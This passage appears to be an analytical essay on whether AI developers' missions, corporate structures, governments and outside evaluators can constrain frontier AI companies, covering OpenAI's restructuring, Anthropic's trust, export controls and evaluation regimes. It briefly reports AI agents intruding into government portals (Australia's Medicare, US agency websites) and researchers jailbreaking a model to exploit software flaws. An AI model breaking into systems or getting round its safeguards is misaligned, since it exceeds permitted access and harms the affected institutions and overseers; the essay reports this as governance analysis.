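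A restriction should have an expiry date if its purpose is to provide a head start. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. By then, any criminal with suitable computers could run something nearly as good, so keeping Mythos Preview from honest security researchers would have protected very few people. Stronger versions may still need restricting, but the developer should have to make a new case for it. For example, a restriction could lapse after six months unless an outside body agreed to renew it.

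Limits on the company's own use would be the most revealing. Suppose a developer withholds a model for four months because it doubts it can control the model. Under a 14-day rule, it could spend the remaining three and a half months using that model to build a better one. A stricter rule would bar the company from using the model for capabilities research until outsiders could use it too, but would still let staff study its safety. The company would then have a strong reason to solve the control problem quickly, but also a reason to declare it solved too early, so somebody outside the company would have to check.

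## Whether missions and company structures bind their leaders

Anthropic can abandon its 14-day wait at any time, because nobody outside the company can enforce it. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have all tried to give somebody that kind of power over their leaders. OpenAI put a charity in charge of its business, and Anthropic created a trust that chooses most of its directors. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when they sold their company to Google.

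A company's mission and structure may be meant to stop investors from pushing its leaders towards profit, or to stop the leaders from doing whatever they want. These aims can conflict, because shareholders who cannot pressure a chief executive usually cannot remove one either.

### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not to advance "the private gain of any person". A nonprofit has no shareholders, so OpenAI's donors could not demand a return. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole".

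Humanity cannot easily go to court to enforce the duty that OpenAI declares to it in its Charter, but Delaware's attorney general can. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that for OpenAI, this means "all of humanity". The attorney general is elected only by the voters of Delaware, a small state. California's attorney general has similar powers because OpenAI holds its charitable assets there.

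By 2019 OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit board's control. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, describes the safeguards in this structure. Investors could earn returns only up to a cap, and the nonprofit would own any returns above it. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came before their financial stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit would govern it.

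In 2020 Altman gave a good reason for OpenAI's safeguards. He said a successful AGI developer might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should have that. In May 2023 he listed the safeguards for Congress as evidence that OpenAI would stay focused on its mission. Six months later, the directors used their most important power and dismissed him.

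### The dismissal of Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and most of the directors who had removed him soon left. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft.

The board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, and no investor could veto its decision. But it also needed the employees to stay. They had agreed that the Charter came before their shares, but they could still resign, and Microsoft was offering them jobs. Altman was put back in charge in 2023 because the employees refused to go along with the board. Musk had likewise failed to take control of OpenAI in 2017 because people he depended on would not go along with him.

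It is less clear that this tested the mission. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, prompted Altman's dismissal, while Fortune says that safety was reportedly part of the reason. The directors explained very little in public at the time. If they had told the staff that Altman was about to release a dangerous model, more employees might have supported them. Even so, a board that needs the staff's support to act has much less power than its legal documents give it.

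There is also a case against giving such boards more power, since directors can be wrong about what the mission requires. If nobody can replace them, the company has only moved unaccountable power from its chief executive to its board. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure to that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker whose independent board could make political decisions that its owner, Unilever, had to accept. A critic quoted in the article complains that the directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it harmed Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed".

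### The plan to end nonprofit control

The dismissal started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares and funded charitable work in health care, education and science, but it would have lost control of the business.

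Hedley and colleagues wrote to the attorneys general in April 2025 to oppose this plan. They included former OpenAI employees, professors of corporate law and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton. Their main concern was who could go to court. As long as the nonprofit stayed in control, the attorneys general could enforce its duty to the public. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and purpose, and most of them would presumably want more profit.

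They also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to support other good causes. The comparison assumes that AGI will matter as much as the atomic bomb did, which OpenAI's leaders could hardly dispute.

OpenAI answered that it needed to compete. In a court filing, it said that all its significant competitors could offer ordinary shares to investors and recruits, and that its unusual structure made it harder to attract either. Some investors had insisted on the right to take their money back if OpenAI did not simplify its structure. OpenAI also said that its board could not directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, and that the change would create one of the best-funded nonprofits in history.

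This is the argument that a careful company can do little good unless it stays at the front. Hedley and colleagues replied that OpenAI had designed its structure to put the mission ahead of competitive success, knowing this would have drawbacks. Competing better would serve the mission only if the world was better off with OpenAI building AGI than with someone else building it. They thought OpenAI differed from its competitors mainly in its legal duty to humanity, which it was proposing to give up. They also accused it of breaking a promise to devote 20% of its computing power to the team responsible for making AGI safe, a promise that no outsider could have enforced.

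They also pointed out that OpenAI had never explained why it had to end nonprofit control to offer the simpler shares investors wanted. Later events supported this point. After pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and the company still became a public benefit corporation that could issue ordinary shares.

### What the attorneys general obtained

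Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, announced on 28 October 2025 that she would not oppose the revised plan. In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
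- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

Stokel-Walker reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained a signed memorandum with similar terms on directors and on the committee's powers. The foundation owns only 26% of the company, so its control depends on its right to choose the directors. The company must also follow the Charter's principles, so the promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead still applies, at least formally.

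But the conditions protect the public better from a dangerous model than from a company that is becoming too powerful. Suppose that OpenAI wanted to sell one government exclusive use of its best model. If the model were safe, in the sense that it did what its users asked, the directors could treat the sale as an ordinary business decision and weigh the money against the mission. Under the 2019 structure, the mission was supposed to come first in every decision.

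Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely appointing and supervising themselves. Stokel-Walker quotes Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, who thinks the settlement is stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals but says of directors on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher, joined that board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline for having a second director who sits only on that board. Both men can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

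When OpenAI wants to release a model, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can intervene, but it would have to be willing to overrule a chief executive who has already outlasted one board.

Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was an attempt to exert control, but its failure supports the broader criticism. The committee may still have influence that outsiders cannot see, since Altman may not propose a release that he expects it to reject. Aprill notes that companies need not publish much about how well their governance works, so it is very hard to tell an effective committee from an idle one.

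### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, asking a court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He claimed that his early dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, a legal commitment to use his donations for a particular purpose, and that they had broken it by turning OpenAI into a commercial business. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust.

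On 18 May 2026, a jury unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed his claims. Neither ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Even if Musk won an appeal on the deadline, a court would still have to consider the rest of the case.

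Filing deadlines make it especially hard to enforce a mission in court, because companies tend to move away from their missions gradually. A donor who sues after the first small change may struggle to show any harm. If the donor waits until the harm is obvious, the company can point to that first change and say the suit is too late. This does not excuse Musk, who had excellent lawyers and had known about the plans for a for-profit company since 2017. But it does mean the verdict should neither reassure people who think OpenAI betrayed its mission nor count as evidence for their view.

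### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, with the stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, though it does not run the company. Those four could outvote the other three on any board decision, including whether to replace Amodei.

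The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who works in global health; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One seat was vacant. The share prospectus Anthropic filed that month lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, but none of the four became known for work in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

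Anthropic changed its structure when it went public in November 2026. It gave a company owned by its seven co-founders a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot dilute this share's vote by issuing new shares. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The special share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, the founders can elect the three directors the trust does not choose. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two of those directors and a group of investors elected the third.

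The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes partly to protect them from shareholder pressure. That may well help the mission, because shareholders would probably have objected to delays like the one Amodei announced in November. The extra votes don't protect the founders from one another, and each founder's pledge to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares should weaken the temptation to put profit first. But if the founders abandoned the mission, public shareholders could do little about it.

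The trust has four seats on the board, a majority of one, but its hold on one of them is weaker. According to 凤凰网, which relays a TechCrunch report, if the trust names somebody to that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is on that committee.

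If the employees sided with the founders, the trust could be sure of only three of the seven seats. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Staff support decided the outcome at OpenAI in 2023, and Anthropic has since given its staff a formal role in any similar dispute. Employees could use that role to protect the company from bad trustees. But they have a lot of money in Anthropic, so they might be reluctant to support trustees who wanted to stop a profitable model.

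The trust has already lost its board majority through a vacancy. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors from the trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that the chief executive broke ties under the rules then in force. If the board had split along those lines, Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote. There is no sign that it did. But the trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, and they left it empty while Anthropic was preparing the largest change to its governance in years.

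It is also unclear how often important decisions would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, has seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether Anthropic releases a dangerous model. Under the company's safety policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer can usually decide without the board. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops thinks this is meant to give the trust's directors time to intervene. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions but calls it opaque. In early October, Anthropic had still not published the agreement that governs the trust.

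The trust will become more powerful when the founders leave, since their special share will eventually disappear and the trust's has no expiry date. That could be too late for it to have much control over the most important decisions, even if it restrains the founders' successors effectively. If AI automates most AI research in the next few years, as Anthropic and OpenAI both hope, the founders will probably still be in charge when it happens.

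### Asking Claude to refuse

As another safeguard, Anthropic trains its AI, Claude, to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This instruction is in the new constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Like Forethought, Anthropic worries that AI could replace the people whose refusal can stop a seizure of power, so it wants Claude to refuse as a soldier or an official might.

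Claude is supposed to consider whether somebody is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. These are sensible questions, but a model that sees only one task at a time may not be able to answer them. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company that keeps its best model for its own use, trained that model on the same instruction. The model would presumably refuse to plan a coup. But it might still speed up Larkfield's research, negotiate its chip contracts and write its replies to regulators, because each is normal work for a company.

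A bigger weakness is that Anthropic wrote the instruction and can change it. The constitution also tells Claude not to resist retraining, even when it disagrees with Anthropic. This is for a good reason, since people would need to be able to correct Claude if training had given it bad values. But it means Claude can refuse an illegitimate order only until someone with access to its training retrains it to obey. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, so an executive who wanted an obedient model might be able to use one of those instead of changing Claude.

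The instruction still offers some protection. Claude would refuse an executive who acted on impulse, and retraining a model takes time and the help of colleagues who might object. Because Anthropic has published the instruction, employees would also know that quietly removing it was wrong. All of this depends on having enough employees to notice. If ten people and a large number of AI systems did all the training, those ten could rewrite Claude's values in private, and the instruction would protect the public only from people outside that group.

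### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures while their founders were largely in control. DeepMind's founders sought similar protection when they sold the company to Google in 2014, making an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google agreed, but it never publicly named the board's members or described any of their decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether the board restrained Google or even met.

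DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing to the proposal. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and Hassabis took charge of the combined group, Google DeepMind.

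Google had funded DeepMind's research for years and, unsurprisingly, refused to give up control. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still have chosen another buyer or stayed independent. They used it to get an ethics board, but not a public say in what it did. Musk and Altman feared DeepMind because they thought Hassabis might control AGI, but by 2021 it was clear that Google could overrule him on who would own it.

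### What would show that a mission binds

The three companies' rules have had very different results:

| Rule | Who could enforce it | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board can dismiss the chief executive | The board | Altman's dismissal in 2023 | Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left |
| OpenAI's nonprofit must pursue its charitable purpose | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control | OpenAI kept nonprofit control and accepted conditions |
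| OpenAI must use donations for its original mission | Musk, as a donor, through the courts | His lawsuit | The judge dismissed it as too late |
| OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release | The committee | No publicly known halt | Unknown |
| Anthropic's trust chooses most of the directors | The trustees | A vacancy from May to at least late October 2026 | The trust's directors had no majority |
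| Claude must not help to concentrate power illegitimately | Anthropic | No publicly known order to do so | Unknown |
| Google must have an ethics board for DeepMind | DeepMind's founders, under the terms of sale | DeepMind's bid for independence | Google kept control |

Only the attorneys general clearly changed what a company's leaders planned to do. They did not work for OpenAI or own shares in it, and its employees could not force them out by threatening to resign. OpenAI also needed their cooperation to restructure without a legal fight. They will have less influence over decisions that do not require their consent, such as how OpenAI uses a model internally.

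A mission can be shown to bind a company's leader only if someone enforces it against the leader's wishes when obeying it requires a major sacrifice. Suppose that OpenAI's safety committee blocked a model that Altman wanted to release, and OpenAI lost its lead as a result. If the model was still unreleased a year later and the committee's members still had their jobs, that would be much stronger evidence that the mission binds than any condition in a legal agreement. At Anthropic, the equivalent would be the trust appointing a director whom the founders opposed, or the directors stopping a training run that Amodei wanted.

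A good structure might never produce such a dispute, because leaders would avoid proposing things they knew somebody would block. The companies could make that easier to judge by publishing how often their committees asked for a delay or a new safeguard, and what happened next. loops also wants Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the separate voting agreement, which might limit whom the trust can choose as directors. If the founders could dissolve the trust with the help of a few large shareholders, for example, it would be a much weaker check than it appears.

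Outside evaluators could test Claude's instruction by posing as Anthropic executives and asking the company's internal models to hide a dangerous capability from a regulator or help rig a board vote. They would have to repeat the test after each round of training and include the specialised models, since a refusal from the public version of Claude would be little evidence of how a model that only a few employees could use would behave. They would also need the right to publish a bad result without Anthropic's permission.

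## Whether governments and outside evaluators can overrule a leading developer

Delaware's attorney general could change OpenAI's plans because the company needed her cooperation. It is harder to make a leading developer do something it badly wants to avoid, but the American government did so on 12 June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release.

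### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The Commerce Department used export controls, which usually restrict the sale of sensitive technology to other countries, to bar every foreign national from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody that night.

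The government acted after hearing that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

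A government can stop a leading developer from selling a model. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, yet it complied within hours with an order it thought was a mistake. But the order only controlled who could use the models, and Anthropic's American staff could presumably keep using them for research. Larkfield, the hypothetical company with the private model, would have lost its foreign researchers' help under such an order, but it had no sales to lose.

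The government was much worse at giving reasons. Anthropic said the letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern, although officials told the company separately about the bypass. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the problem and said the company's conduct had created a lack of trust. Anthropic answered that it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process Congress has written into law.

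Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the June order was mainly another attempt to hurt Anthropic, a company the administration disliked. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

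A more innocent explanation is that officials were frightened, because Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. Kahn quotes cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it. Officials may have been both frightened and vindictive, and without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

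### Whether this is licensing in practice

Ten days before the withdrawal, Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is "covered". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence.

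Government pressure limited OpenAI's next release, although the request was voluntary. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said the government had asked for the limited launch, which he called "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

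Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He makes the case at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step creates a licence, but that together the steps let the government set the standard and decide who gets early access to a model and when the public can have it. A company that has watched a competitor lose its newest product overnight is unlikely to refuse a government request.

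Free-market critics reached a conclusion similar to that of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls Trump's AI order an involuntary preapproval regime. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), published the day Trump signed the order, welcomes its voluntary approach but warns that the review could become gatekeeping that favours established companies.

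The law is less clear than the politics. A commentary in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory permit system without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. In June, the Commerce Department relied on an existing power, export controls, in a way that the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes as the first known American use of this kind. A developer could challenge such an order, but it might lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled.

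"Licensing in practice" is a fair description for public releases, but less so for training or internal use. The 30 days of government access come before a planned release, so a company that planned no release would never reach that stage. A true licensing system would also publish its conditions and let a company appeal a refusal, protections that developers currently lack.

### The framework nobody can read

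The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. But the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

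Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework itself. In 28 others, the government told AI companies which partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the partners' names come from companies' confidential customer lists.

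Some of this secrecy is sensible. A classified test of hacking ability would be less useful if developers could train their models to pass it, and a list of early users might tell spies whom to target. These reasons apply less to the rules for taking part. A hospital that wants early access to a model cannot find out how to qualify. If turned down, it may not know whether the developer or the government objected.

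The public may also be learning less about the models. According to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing body was told to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Officials can ask a leading developer what it is doing and demand reasons, but voters have little way to judge what officials do with the answers.

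### Promises without penalties

Company leaders signed their "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch on 29 September. About 20 executives and investors attended, according to Görgen. The text encourages companies to adopt controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an "independent committee", which Mark Zuckerberg said meant the company's board. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so Meta's auditor would report to people he can replace.

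No public authority receives the reports. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said there would be "consequences" for breaking the agreement but did not say what they were. Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues. Those agencies can enforce existing laws, but the agreement is only a moral commitment and does not add a law for them to enforce.

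The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, has more government signatories but is no easier to enforce. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it would be hard to prove that a company had broken its commitments, and the text contains no obvious basis for penalties.

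OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also planning a self-regulatory body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, for early 2027. Its tasks would include deciding how companies report incidents. OpenAI's recent conduct gives outsiders a reason to want a say in that decision. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and days later omitted the case from a published list of incidents.

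Australia's experience also shows that some governments have much more power over a developer than others. Its prime minister could criticise OpenAI in public and its courts might fine the company, but Australia had no control over most of the people and computers that produced the agent. Only a few governments could physically stop a frontier developer, and the most important of them is the US government.

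### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside researchers can find things a company has missed. OpenAI had not noticed that its agents had accessed Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission websites until Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. Evaluators who work inside a company should be able to find more.

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic decides how much access each outside evaluator gets, and it gives METR the most. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each group works within a scope it has agreed with the company. The groups publish independently,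 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. They have similar access, but METR's staff have less power to act on what they find. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can restrict the bank's business, and the bank cannot refuse examination. METR can publish a worrying report, but neither it nor OpenAI's four assessors can stop a model. Both companies invited their evaluators in, and presumably either could stop inviting them.

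Redactions can also make a report less informative, as they did with METR's earlier study of Anthropic's research speed. Each redaction may be justified, but readers of the redacted version have to trust METR's judgement of what is missing. A regulator with the right to read the full version could reduce this problem without revealing the company's secrets to its competitors.

Outside evaluators still help considerably. They can find out what the company is doing with its unreleased models and ask its staff why. A government with the power to stop a dangerous training run would also need someone who understood the run well enough to know when to stop it.

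### What the law requires now

California has required frontier developers to disclose some of this information since 1 January 2026, when its law SB 53 took effect. Its main duties, as Anthropic summarised them when it endorsed the bill, are to:

- publish a report on catastrophic risks before deploying a powerful new model;
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days;
- give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models used internally;
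- protect whistleblowers.

A company must also follow its own published safety framework or face a fine. Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply. Wu (2025), in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, quotes the company as saying that the law prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. The law does less to prevent them from doing so openly.

The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic spends on computing power about every 35 minutes under its agreement with SpaceX. The law also does not let California block a model. It covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computation, so a developer that found a much more efficient way to train could build a leading model that the law would not cover.

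Congress could weaken even these duties. Trump wants a federal law that would override state rules on AI. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress not to override state rules without passing a rigorous federal law that requires independent safety tests.

The European Union has stronger formal powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. But a company could give up its European sales and keep training in the United States, and the Act may not cover a model that a company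 uses only for its own research.

A court could go further than either law. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite industry leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

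A judge who agreed could issue a binding order against the companies. But private plaintiffs under this law generally must show that they lost money or property, and a judge may be reluctant to decide the future of an industry under a statute aimed at dishonest traders. The companies would also appeal. The suit is more likely to force them to disclose documents than to stop a training run soon.

The existing checks are weakest for a model that never leaves the company:

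| Check | Who receives the information | Who can stop or penalise the company | What it can do about an internal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal framework and export controls | Federal agencies | The Commerce Department | Bar foreign staff from using it |
| White House commitment | The company's own board | No public authority | Recommend controls during training |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, then the public after redactions | Nobody | Examine it and publish concerns |
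| California's SB 53 | The state, and the public in part | The state's attorney general, through fines | Require a confidential summary of its risks |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission, through fines and withdrawals | Possibly nothing, if it is purely for research |

### Proposals for a power to stop

Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research institute LawAI says that voluntary reports from the companies have "proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, the power to investigate and a better view of internal deployment. These would help a government find out what a company is doing, but somebody would still need the authority to act on what it learns.

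Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would let the government block risky training as well as risky releases. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier. It would fill the largest gap in the table, because the government could act while a model was still inside the company. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

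Altman's proposals include limits but don't name anyone to enforce them. He told the UN Security Council in September that companies should not train models unless they can make a strong case that the models will stay under human control. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman wants common standards so that countries can compare evidence and verify compliance. But until somebody else can reject a company's case for training a model, the company will make the decision alone.

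António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on 23 November for countries to agree within a year on a global AI framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A global body could protect countries like Australia that have no frontier developer. But it would depend on the American government to enforce its decisions at a data centre in Texas, because it could not send in police itself.

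Any power to stop a model also has to work quickly, and quick decisions are harder to check. American agencies usually have to consult the public before they make a rule, which can take longer than training a new model. Congress could exempt an AI regulator from some of these procedures, but they are among the main ways to hold it to account. The Center for American Progress suggests letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the decision. That would allow action within hours while making officials justify it soon afterwards.

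The US Constitution may limit such a law too. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. Otherwise, a company might persuade a court to strike down the whole system just when the government needed it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

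Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry instead of the public. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, applied the term to Amodei's November plan. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford audits and lawyers that would ruin a small competitor, so it may gain from a strict law even if it dislikes the law. Amodei also has unusual access to the people who would write such a law. Görgen reports that Amodei dined alone with Trump two days before the White House lunch, and the next day brought the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill.

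Amodei writes that Anthropic has supported regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. His plan partly answers that accusation, though the support alone does not. A law that covers only the most capable models would leave small companies alone until they approached the frontier. A compulsory wait before using a new model for research would set back the leader most, because the leader would be waiting to use the best model. Anthropic also kept asking for a government power to block models after the government had blocked Anthropic's own.

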